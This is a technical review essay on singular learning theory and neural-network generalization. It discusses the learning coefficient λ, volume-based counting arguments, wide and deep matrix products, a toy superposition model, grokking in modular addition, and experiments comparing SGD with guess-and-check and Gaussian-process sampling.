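Vaintrob's first point is that exact singularities are infinitely rare. If we choose a 2×2 target at random, the probability that it is exactly zero is 0. Almost every target has λ = 3/2, including those of rank two, which a column times a row can only approximate. The value is below 2 only because we can always stretch the column and shrink the row without changing their product. He calls such reductions "gauge" corrections and considers them small compared with the apparent degeneracy that people measure in networks.

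In the polynomial model with powers, a small extra term changed λ. Vaintrob expects the same whenever a network only approximates some ideal algorithm, for instance by imitating a polynomial with S-shaped units. He gives no proof for neural networks in general, and there is at least one partial exception. A ReLU unit that is off for every input stays off under small changes to the weights, so the flatness around a solution with such a unit remains when the target changes slightly.

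Vaintrob's second point is that Watanabe's theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets the number of examples, n, grow. At finite n, the errors can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters, and in the worst case it takes exponentially many examples to guarantee the theorem's prediction.

Suppose 100 separate copies of the 2×2 model each have a target of strength 0.01, and we require a loss below 0.00001 in every copy. If we treat the targets as zero, we overestimate the volume of each copy by a factor of 10, and the combined volume by a factor of 10^100. The free energy is a logarithm, so its error is only about 230, or 2.3 for each copy. That could be a small fraction of the total free energy, but it is more than enough to reverse a comparison between two solutions.

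Vaintrob admits that these two points aren't strong on their own, because worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic in practice. So he turns to an example based on real weight matrices. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a product of two thin matrices replaces or supplements one of a network's weight matrices. If we freeze everything else and measure the loss by how well the product approximates a matrix W, the problem is again to learn a product of two matrices.

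According to Vaintrob, the exact Bayesian answer for this problem depends only on the singular values of W. The singular theory applies only if the small singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. But in real weight matrices, most of the singular values roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob strongly denies that treating the values beyond some cutoff as zero would give roughly the right free energy, and says that even the rate at which the free energy grows with n would be wrong.

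He doesn't show the calculation and says he is "blackboxing a lot of math", but a rough estimate supports him. With α = 0.5, 1/s² is i. If we put the cutoff after the 100th value, n has to be far above 100 for the 100th value to be clearly nonzero, and far below 101 for the 101st to still look like zero, which is impossible. More noise in the data doesn't help, because it multiplies both thresholds by the same factor.

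The same count may explain why the growth rate is wrong. The effective rank, which is the number of singular values distinguishable from zero given the data, grows in proportion to n if α = 0.5 and as n^1.25 if α = 0.4. The singular formula with a cutoff holds this rank fixed, and its complexity penalty grows only as log n. The formula works once there are enough data to distinguish every singular value from zero, but the matrix then has full rank and is no longer simple in the theory's sense.

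Vaintrob mentions two ways to rescue the singular prediction. The singular values that don't follow the power law might matter more than the rest, or low-rank approximation might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in networks. I think the second is the more serious possibility, because the example assumes that every small singular value of W affects the loss. In a working network, many of them may hardly affect the outputs. (He also has a second example, a network that learns modular addition, where he says the leading term of the free energy doesn't come from a singularity at all.)

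In his comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, Murfet said that examples in Watanabe's textbooks show the theory's effects at ordinary sample sizes. He didn't discuss the power-law example, but his claim is compatible with the near-zero target, where a sample of 1,000 shows a singular effect, although not the one that the exact λ describes.

Vaintrob values much of the experimental work done under the name of singular learning theory. He would describe its measurements in terms from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity, because these apply even without a nearby singularity. If he is right, an estimated λ can remain a useful measure of complexity, but Watanabe's theorem doesn't explain why. He still hopes singularities will turn out to matter in some smaller set of variables than the weights.

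### Wide products: guess-and-check stops learning

In these calculations, the examples determined every entry of the matrix. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder problem of predicting parts of a matrix that the training data don't cover.

The learner is given n measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly. Alexander and colleagues measure generalization by the error in the directions that the measurements don't constrain. The learner represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices, where d is the depth, possibly with an activation function between them. The hidden layers have width k, which is large enough to represent a matrix of any rank.

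Here, guess-and-check stops once the training loss falls below a fixed threshold. The weights are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric about zero and whose scale shrinks as the width grows, as in standard initialization methods. The activation function must be antisymmetric, such as tanh or the identity (no activation), and meet some mild technical conditions.

Under these assumptions, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check becomes useless as the width grows. The probability that a network generalizes well, given that it fits the training data, approaches the probability that a random network generalizes well. If the weights are Gaussian, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

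The 2×2 case shows why. With width one, the matrix is a column (a, b) times a row (c, d), so its entries satisfy ac × bd = ad × bc, and any three nonzero entries determine the fourth. With two layers and width k, each entry is a sum of k independent products, and the relation holds only term by term. For Gaussian weights scaled so that each entry has variance 1, the average product of all four entries is 1/k, which falls from 1 at width one to 0.01 at width 100.

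By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is approximately Gaussian. The proof shows that in the limit the entries of the whole matrix become independent Gaussian variables, at any depth. The measured and unmeasured directions are at right angles, so the matrix's components along them also become independent, and fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix.

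Gradient descent does much better. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for two layers without an activation function. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so they reveal any low-rank error. Under this assumption, gradient descent from very small random weights recovers the matrix with high probability at any width, and the chance of failure falls exponentially as the width grows. From such a start, the weights grow fastest along the target's strongest patterns, so the product fits those patterns first.

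Alexander and colleagues also ran the comparison on 5×5 targets of rank one with 15 measurements, which leave ten directions unmeasured. With two layers, guess-and-check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a random draw. Gradient descent did well at every width. The same pattern appeared with no activation, tanh and leaky ReLU (which the theorem doesn't cover), although gradient descent was less accurate with leaky ReLU. They couldn't test ordinary ReLU, because it sets so many entries to zero that guess-and-check took too long to find a fit.

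The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues for a plain student requires more examples as the student gets wider, while the new theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed as the width grows, so the two results are compatible. The theorem also fixes the training threshold, so guess-and-check might still generalize at any given width if the threshold were small enough.

### Does λ predict the failure?

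The learning coefficient loses its preference for low rank as well. For a 5×5 target and two layers without an activation function, Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives these values of λ:

| Width, k | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | cannot be expressed |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 11.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 9 or more | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At width nine or more, λ is 12.5 for every target, which is half the number of entries. The leading term of the Bayes generalization error is therefore the same as in ordinary regression on 25 separate numbers. Extra weights do not increase this term, however many there are, but they no longer reduce it for simple targets.

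This agrees with the theorem on guess-and-check because both describe the posterior. Both explanations require training to behave like Bayesian sampling, so the success of gradient descent is a problem for them.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because guess-and-check draws weights of the standard size, while gradient descent starts from much smaller ones. The theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights to shrink at least as fast as k^(−27/2). A Bayesian whose prior used such small weights would also strongly prefer low rank.

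Suppose three entries of a 2×2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is x. The smallest sum of squared weights in a two-layer product that gives a matrix is twice the sum of the matrix's singular values. Here it is 4 at x = 1, where the matrix has rank one, and about 4.47 at x = 0. If each weight is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the most probable setting for x = 1 has about 18 billion times the density of the most probable setting for x = 0. At a fixed width, reducing the standard deviation makes the preference for x = 1 as strong as we like. If we keep the standard deviation fixed and increase the width, the number of settings that give other matrices outweighs this preference.

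The two theorems don't show that gradient descent would beat guess-and-check if both used the same very small weights. Nobody could run that version of guess-and-check, because a fit would be too rare, but among the weights that fit, those giving the right answer would probably take up more volume. The learning coefficient doesn't reflect the effect of using small weights, because the scale of the prior affects only the volume constant and how much data the asymptotic formula needs.

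### Deep products: guess-and-check succeeds

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that for a fixed width, guess-and-check generalizes better as the number of layers, d, grows. The probability that a network that fits the training data generalizes badly is at most proportional to 1/d.

The assumptions are stronger. There is no activation function, and the target has rank one and size one. The weights are Gaussian, and after each draw the learner rescales them so that their product also has size one. The measurements must roughly preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less.

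The proof uses the fact that a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and over many layers one direction ends up stretched far more than the rest. If the learned matrix and the target are both close to rank one, their difference is close to rank two. The measurements preserve the size of such a difference, so a network that matches the measurements must be close to the target everywhere.

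This process is slower in wider networks. For long products of square Gaussian matrices, we can calculate how fast the second singular value typically shrinks relative to the first. The ratio halves with each extra layer for 2×2 matrices, but falls by about 13% for 5×5 matrices and by only about 0.5% for 100×100 matrices. A wide network must therefore be extremely deep before the effect appears, which fits Alexander and colleagues' conclusion that the outcome depends on how width compares with depth.

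In experiments with width five, guess-and-check approached the accuracy of gradient descent as the depth increased to ten. The experiments stopped at that depth because gradient descent became too slow in deeper products, where the gradients become very small.

Very deep random products tend to be close to rank one, whatever the target. This bias is ideal here because the theorem assumes a rank-one target, but it would make a target with two equally strong patterns very hard to find. A bias towards simplicity can therefore be too strong, as Mingard and colleagues suspected for Boolean functions. In these products, the strength of the bias depends on the ratio of depth to width.

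## Small models in which two solutions compete

If a Bayesian learner's preferences depend on the volume of near-solutions, λ may just be a complicated way of measuring that volume. Skalse loosely summarized singular learning theory as the claim that regions with a low λ have a larger volume, and that this larger volume eventually outweighs everything else. Erdil, another critic, suspected in *My impression of singular learning theory* that the theory restates a simple counting argument in harder mathematics. Murfet replied to Skalse that λ measures something different: how hard it is to improve a solution that is already nearly right.

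Both descriptions fit the formula for V(ε), so we have to look at how much the difference matters at real sample sizes. Researchers have studied this in a tiny autoencoder and a network that learns modular addition.

### The cost of improving a solution

On Murfet's reading, improving a solution with λ = 7 takes about seven more bits each time we halve the tolerance ε, regardless of the initial size of the region around it.

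He said that if the free energy formula merely favored solutions that dominate large regions, it would add little to the classical penalty of (d/2) log n. He pointed to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) for a sketch of why a region's volume appears only in the constant term.

The calculation by Chen and colleagues supports an even stronger claim, that the overall size of a region of weight space has no effect of its own on the region's posterior weight. They divide weight space into regions and write each region's posterior weight as its prior volume times the average likelihood inside it. Enlarging a region to include weights that fit badly raises the volume and lowers the average by nearly the same factor, so the product barely changes.

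However, advocates of coarse volume mean the volume of weights that fit the data, not the overall size of a region. This volume is the constant c, or P(f) when the network's outputs are discrete. It does affect the posterior, and the λ log n term outweighs it only slowly, because log n merely doubles when the number of examples grows from a thousand to a million.

### Erdil's counting argument

A computer stores each weight to finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. Erdil defines the complexity of a function f as minus the logarithm of the share of settings that compute it. He then assumes that SGD behaves like a physical system at a fixed temperature, and reaches each setting with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. Adding up the settings that compute f gives

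probability of f ∝ P(f) × e^(−βL(f)),

where β depends on the learning rate. This is the function prior again, with a gradual penalty for errors in place of the all-or-nothing likelihood.

Erdil expects simple functions to have a large P(f) because a flexible network can compute them using only some of the bits in its weights, which leaves the others free to vary. If his measure of complexity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, training approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight. He asked experts what the full theory predicts beyond this.

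One reply said that Erdil had essentially written down the volume definition of λ, and that the harder mathematics is needed only to calculate it. Another commenter said the theory's distinctive claim is that volume concentrates around singular points as the amount of data grows, but saw no reason to expect SGD to move toward them. Erdil accepted that his count describes a single level of precision, while the theory describes what happens as the grid gets finer and the data increase. He did not see what new prediction about neural networks follows from that.

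The discussion also covered the function f(x) = θ1θ2x with the loss θ1²θ2², whose near-solutions form a thickened cross. Every point on the cross computes the zero function, so Erdil's measure of complexity is the same everywhere on it, but the theory favours the centre. Erdil answered that his count also favours the centre if we treat slopes smaller than some η as zero. He estimated that a disc of radius √η around the centre then contains nearly all the settings that count as zero.

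This estimate is wrong, because the contributions along each arm of the cross decrease like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum keeps growing. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with both weights smaller than √η in size make up 1/(1 + log 1/η) of the volume. That is 18% for η = 0.01 and 10% for η = 0.0001. As η shrinks, the volume does concentrate within any fixed distance of the centre, but very slowly.

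Erdil also asked why it matters which weights are likely, when generalization depends only on the function. A commenter suggested that it matters if training stops early. If both weights end up 0.1 too high, the slope is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 near the centre but 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 near the solution (0, 1). The difference is real, but it comes from how the loss behaves near a solution, which a finer version of Erdil's count would also include.

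Erdil's other objection is that if the smooth geometry were essential, networks should have generalized worse as engineers switched to less precise numbers, and he doesn't think they did. But n examples typically determine a weight only to within about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million examples. Rounding weights to a grid finer than this has almost no effect on the volume at the relevant tolerance. Low precision would be a problem for the theory only if n were so large that the grid stopped V(ε) from shrinking.

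For a fixed amount of data, Erdil's count and the free energy formula can describe the same preference. They give different predictions only if someone uses only one of λ and the constant.

### Five features or six

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their version is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It compresses six inputs into two numbers, then reconstructs all six. In each example, one input chosen at random has a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

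We can picture the weights for each input as an arrow in the plane. When an input is active, the network computes each output by multiplying the input's value by the overlap between the arrows for that input and that output, adding a constant called a bias, and replacing any negative result with zero. Inputs whose arrows point in similar directions interfere, because activating one also raises the output for the other.

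Good solutions place the arrows at equal angles. In the hexagon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and each bias is −0.62. The bias suppresses the false signal at a neighbouring output unless the active input is above 0.71, but it also keeps the correct output at zero whenever the active input is below 0.35. The pentagon has less interference but ignores one input completely, which accounts for about 80% of its loss. A variant of the pentagon always outputs the ignored input's average value, 1/12.

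| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Each of the six arrows has two coordinates and a bias, so the network has 18 weights. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the loss, so 17 directions affect the hexagon's loss and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more directions and lowers λ to 7. This freedom is absent with the constant guess, because the sixth arrow must be zero and its bias exactly 1/12.

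The hexagon fits better and the pentagon has the lower λ, so the posterior should prefer the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many. They have equal free energy when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + Δc,

where 0.02055 is the difference in loss, 1.5 is the difference in λ, and Δc is the difference in the constant terms. Chen and colleagues estimate Δc from the prior, a standard normal distribution on each weight. The hexagon's weights are larger, so the prior density is lower there, which gives Δc = 2.75.

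They then drew samples from the actual posterior for datasets of various sizes, using ten random datasets of each size. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the polygon around its arrows and the number of positive biases. Solving the equation with and without each term shows how much that term contributes.

| Terms included | Examples at the switch |
|---|---|
| Loss and constant | 134 |
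| Loss and λ | 445 |
| Loss, λ and constant | 601 |
| Sampled posterior | 600 to 700 |

The classical penalty counts 18 weights in both solutions, so it cancels out, leaving the prediction in the first row, which is far too low. λ corrects most of this error, but with λ alone the predicted switch still comes about 150 examples too early. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of the constant terms "can be significant". Murfet told Skalse that he was pleasantly surprised by how well the formula worked at such small sample sizes.

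The close match is partly luck, because the estimate of Δc leaves out how steeply the loss rises in each direction and how far the pentagon's free weights can move. Adding 1 to Δc moves the predicted switch by about 55 examples, so any Δc between roughly 2.7 and 4.6 would agree with the samples. Chen and colleagues also define the likelihood with half the squared error but the loss with the full squared error. Their definition of the likelihood would put the switch near 1,300 examples, so the sampler presumably used the full squared error.

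The experiment supports using λ as a count of effective parameters, together with a constant that matters at this scale. It doesn't test the theory on more complicated singularities, because both solutions are minimally singular. In such cases λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods than Watanabe's are enough.

### The preferred solution can predict worse

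The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon on new data as well as on the training data, despite its higher λ. This differs from the original puzzle, in which several solutions fit the training data equally well but only some work on new data.

To leading order, a Bayesian restricted to one region has an expected loss of L + λ/n on the next example. By this measure, the hexagon starts to predict better than the pentagon at about 73 examples, long before the posterior switches to it. With 400 examples, the expected loss is about 0.086 for the pentagon and 0.069 for the hexagon, yet the posterior odds from the free energy formula are still about 34 to 1 for the pentagon.

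This is possible because free energy adds up the prediction losses on all the examples seen. The hexagon is harder to learn and predicts badly at first, and it needs hundreds more examples to make up for those early losses. Watanabe and Amari warned of the same effect in their study of targets close to a singularity. So even when the free energy formula correctly describes the posterior, the region where the posterior concentrates may not be the one that would predict best.

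### What SGD did in the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues also trained the autoencoder with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs close to a solution with four corners, so that training would pass through several solutions, and a separate set of 400 runs at weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long periods, at plateaus that matched the known solutions, and then dropped suddenly. The estimated λ rose at each drop.

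By the formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as likely as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, for example because the two solutions are far apart or separated by weights with a high loss.

SGD sometimes moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. The formula predicts that the posterior switches only at about 1,600 examples, and that at 1,000 the plain pentagon is still about 30 times as probable. So in both cases, SGD behaved differently from a sampler of the posterior for its own training set.

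Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size n. The move between the two pentagons satisfies this. But when the loss falls and λ rises, the free energies of the two solutions, as given by the formula, nearly always cross at some n, so the hypothesis would be hard to refute with examples of this kind. Chen and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for two of the observed moves between four-cornered solutions.

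The estimates of λ were also unreliable for the four-cornered solutions. With the standard settings, some were negative, which is impossible for the exponent of a volume. Chen and colleagues say the estimates were still in the correct order, with lower values for more degenerate solutions.

### Memorizing and then generalizing

Modular addition is closer to the original puzzle. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime p, much as nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Networks trained on some of the p² possible sums often memorize them first and do badly on the rest. Much later, when training accuracy is already near perfect, accuracy on the other sums rises sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

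*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. The paper treats which solution has higher posterior probability and when SGD moves between them as separate questions. Singular learning theory can address only the first, because its formulas describe what happens as the dataset grows, while grokking happens on a fixed dataset.

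In Cullen and colleagues' main experiment, p was 53, so there were 2,809 possible sums. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each squaring a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained it from 100 random starting points and estimated the LLC (λ near the current weights) throughout training. The average estimate rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on the unseen sums climbed. They note that Panickssery and Vaintrob reported similar results in 2023.

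The estimates, which use only the training data, show that something about the loss near the weights changes as the network begins to generalize, although the training accuracy hardly moves. However, we can't conclude that the exponent λ changed, because the estimates reflect the volume at a realistic tolerance.

Cullen and colleagues also measured the total curvature of the loss, an older and simpler indicator of flatness. During the transition, the curvature followed the LLC closely, peaking before the network generalized and then falling, so it describes the transition about as well as the LLC does. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise.

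The size of an LLC estimate means very little by itself here, because Cullen and colleagues found that estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only the sampler's settings. They conclude that only estimates made with identical settings can safely be compared, and that theoretical values are difficult to check against measured ones.

### Does the generalizing solution really have a lower λ?

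Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ. In the memorizing phase, they treat the first layer as frozen and let only the second layer learn. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, λ is then between about 2,800 and 27,100. For the generalizing solution, they let both layers vary and assume that every hidden unit makes its own contribution. Each unit has 3p weights, and one direction is lost because we can enlarge its input weights and shrink its output weights without changing anything. This gives

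λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

where K is the number of hidden units. For this network the result is about 80,900.

So the generalizing value of λ is about three times the highest memorizing value, whereas the proposed explanation requires it to be lower. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a generic reference value and say that λ is lower if only some of the units make distinct contributions. It would fall below the highest memorizing value only if fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 units did so. The two formulas also describe different models, since one holds the first layer fixed, so comparing them is weak evidence about what happens within a single network.

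The value of 80,900 has a more basic problem. The network produces 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 output numbers across all 2,809 sums. At an ordinary solution, λ is half the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter these outputs, so it can't exceed about 74,400. The formula gives a larger value because it treats the network as a function of arbitrary inputs, and this task uses only 2,809 of them.

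When we measure the loss only on the training sums, the limit is even lower, and it is the same for memorizing and generalizing solutions. As in the Boolean networks, λ can fall below this limit only at special solutions, such as those in which units duplicate each other. The generalizing solution may well be one of these, but we can't tell from the formulas.

Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC estimate grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, as their formula predicts. They infer that a wide network isn't simply a small one with spare units. Networks of every width they tested eventually generalized despite large differences in λ, which makes it harder to use λ to explain generalization. The λ/n formula doesn't help much either, since n is at most 2,809 and even the lowest λ for a memorizing solution is about that large.

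### What a volume count predicts for modular addition

We can also apply a rough version of Erdil's argument to this task. Suppose that a memorizing network's outputs are unrelated to each other, so that each training sum has a 1 in 53 chance of being right under random weights. Memorizing networks that fit n examples then occupy about 53^(−n), or 2^(−5.7n), of weight space. The networks that compute modular addition fit every example, so their share stays fixed at some value 2^(−C). They occupy more of weight space than the memorizing networks when C is below about 5.7n bits, or 5,700 bits for 1,000 examples.

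Like the account based on λ, this one predicts that the posterior switches from memorizing to generalizing as the dataset grows, but it doesn't require knowing how either volume changes as the tolerance shrinks. Neither account explains why a network trained on a fixed dataset takes so long to make the switch.

If Vaintrob is right that the leading term of the free energy for this task doesn't come from a singularity, the measured LLC could still track generalization, but Watanabe's exponent would not explain why.

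The delay could also have causes that neither account includes. Cullen and colleagues used weight decay, and they cite earlier work that relates grokking to changes in the size of the weights. Weight decay gradually pulls the weights towards zero, which can move a network from one solution to another even if the two have similar probability in the posterior under the original prior.

A commenter in the discussion with Skalse thought that the case showed how different SGD is from Bayesian sampling, and that nothing else could explain why networks capable of learning modular addition sometimes memorize instead. Skalse doubted this, because a memorizing solution has some posterior probability and we should therefore expect training to find it some of the time. He asked whether training finds it much more often than we would expect from the posterior. We can't answer this from an LLC estimate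 alone, because the posterior probability of each solution also depends on its constant.

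## Image classifiers: gradient descent compared with random sampling

To answer Skalse's question about memorizing networks, we need to compare how often SGD finds a given function with how often random sampling from the networks that fit the training data would find it. We can't learn much about trained networks from either explanation unless these two frequencies are close.

Theory only partly supports the idea that SGD samples from a posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of the points it visits approximates a posterior. With the more traditional shrinking learning rate, SGD settles at the optimum instead. The noise must also have the right strength,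 which is a temperature of exactly 1 in the terms of *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Engineers choose their settings to get good test results rather than to meet this condition, so only experiments can show how closely SGD approximates the posterior.

### Two probabilities for one function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues estimated both numbers for several kinds of network. In their main experiment, the networks classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They trained the networks on 10,000 images and tested them on 100 others. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label these images.

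For the first number, they used SGD to train a million networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, each from its own random start. They stopped training each network as soon as it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared.

Nobody could estimate the second number by sampling random networks until some fit the training labels, because a random network would practically never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, the limit that a random network approaches as its layers get wider. In this limit, the network's outputs on any set of images have a joint normal distribution, whose covariances we can calculate from the images. There is an exact formula for conditioning a joint normal distribution on known values, so they could draw a million sets of test outputs, given the training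 labels, without drawing any weights. They counted a positive output as one class and a negative output as the other.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under each method. The two methods' probability estimates for each of these typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

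Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with four variants of SGD, on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They also tried convolutional networks and a network for text. Adding a pooling step, which helps a convolutional network recognize a pattern wherever it appears, raised the probability of the best labelling under both methods. The results of the two methods matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

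The optimizer's settings still affected the error. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain these changes. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects. They distinguish the question of why overparameterized networks generalize at all from that of how to tune a network that already does, and they claim to answer only the first.

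### Large targets are easier to hit

The probability of a function under SGD is the share of starting points from which training reaches it, while its posterior probability is its share of the weight settings that fit the training data. These two probabilities have no general reason to match, but Mingard and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting them to correlate. If the volumes of different functions vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, other influences on training would have to be enormous to cancel the advantage of the functions with the largest volumes.

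They compare this with the evolution of RNA. RNA folds into different shapes depending on its sequence, and some shapes result from far more sequences than others. An evolving population tends to find these common shapes first, roughly in proportion to how often they would appear in random sequences. This doesn't require the population to reach a long-run equilibrium, which suits a theory of networks that stop training at the first perfect fit.

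If this argument is right, gradient descent and random sampling should match less closely when the volumes are more equal. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomizing 20% of the MNIST training labels, which weakens the posterior's bias toward accurate labellings. The average error on 50 test images was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's.

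Training still found nearly all the high-probability functions, but most runs ended at other functions that sampling almost never produced. This partly answers Skalse's question. At least when some labels are wrong, training can end at poor solutions far more often than their posterior probability would imply.

### How much the agreement shows

Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. The probability of a labelling is then roughly a product of one probability per image, so two learners will give labellings similar probabilities if the same images are hard for both. This makes agreement within a factor of ten less surprising than it looks, given that, as they point out, an average labelling has a probability of only 10^(−30).

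Suppose ten of the 100 images are ambiguous and two learners always get the other 90 right. One gets each ambiguous image wrong 16% of the time and the other 19%, so their average errors are 1.6% and 1.9%. Their probabilities of producing any given labelling with up to five errors then differ by less than a factor of two, however differently the learners work internally. The similar error rates are therefore better evidence for the volume account than the similar labelling probabilities.

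The small test set is hard to avoid because doubling its size roughly squares the number of samples needed. A test set of 200 images would require about 10^12 trained networks. Mingard and colleagues checked other small test sets and found similar results.

The Gaussian process is a more serious limitation, because it is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit, but Pakman and colleagues object that the result doesn't directly apply to the finite networks people use. (Infinite width doesn't stop this kind of network from learning, as it does in the wide matrix products that Alexander and colleagues studied, because the outputs on two similar photographs remain correlated.)

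How the Gaussian process uses the labels also matters. In the main experiment, it conditioned on outputs close to the numerical targets +1 and −1. Guess-and-check accepts any output with the correct sign, which is much weaker information. For example, suppose the outputs on a training image and a similar test image are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If we know only that the training output is positive, the test output has the wrong sign 14% of the time. If we know that the training output is exactly 1, this falls to 2%.

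With 10,000 images the difference is probably much smaller, because each test image has many similar training images. Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior with the all-or-nothing likelihood for networks trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which required a further approximation. The posterior again gave much higher probability to accurate labellings, but it matched the optimizers less closely. They suspect that the approximation caused the mismatch, although some of it could be real.

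### Guess-and-check on sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022) and tested it directly with guess-and-check. They drew random weights for small versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network, and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. They found that these networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss, and concluded that the bias of SGD was only a secondary cause of generalization.

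*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers first trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks from each method that fit the images perfectly. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's barely changed.

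Large initial weights produce large outputs. The cross-entropy loss pushes the outputs toward the correct class with a strength of 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the correct class's lead. The strength is 0.27 at g = 1 and about two billionths at g = 20, so a network that starts with large outputs almost stops learning once it has every label right. Its margin, which is how far an image can change before the network's answer changes, stays small. With smaller initial weights, the network keeps learning after it fits every label, and the margin grows.

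Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem. Peleg and Hein's networks used ReLU units without added constants, so doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs and leaves every classification the same.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from a standard initialization. Peleg and Hein infer that the functions SGD tends to find fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and their experiment supports this well for 16 training images.

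The other disagreement is about how to compare losses. A network with no training errors can reduce its loss towards zero just by enlarging its weights, so the raw loss is a poor measure of the function. Chiang and colleagues measured the overall size of each layer's weights and divided the network's output by the product of these sizes. Peleg and Hein object that this measure changes with the width of a layer even when the function behaves in the same way. For example, a layer that passes its input through unchanged has size 8 if the input is 64 numbers and size 11.3 if it is 128.

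Peleg and Hein instead normalized the loss by dividing by the steepest slope of the network's output that they found on any training or test image. Guess-and-check seemed to improve in wider networks when they were compared at the same value of the old normalized loss, but to get worse when they were compared at the same value of the new one. Since the choice of normalization can reverse the conclusion, Peleg and Hein based their main claims on average test accuracy, which doesn't need to be normalized.

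By that measure, making networks wider helped SGD and made almost no difference to guess-and-check. Making them deeper hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. They found this pattern in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but note that deeper networks may do better with more data.

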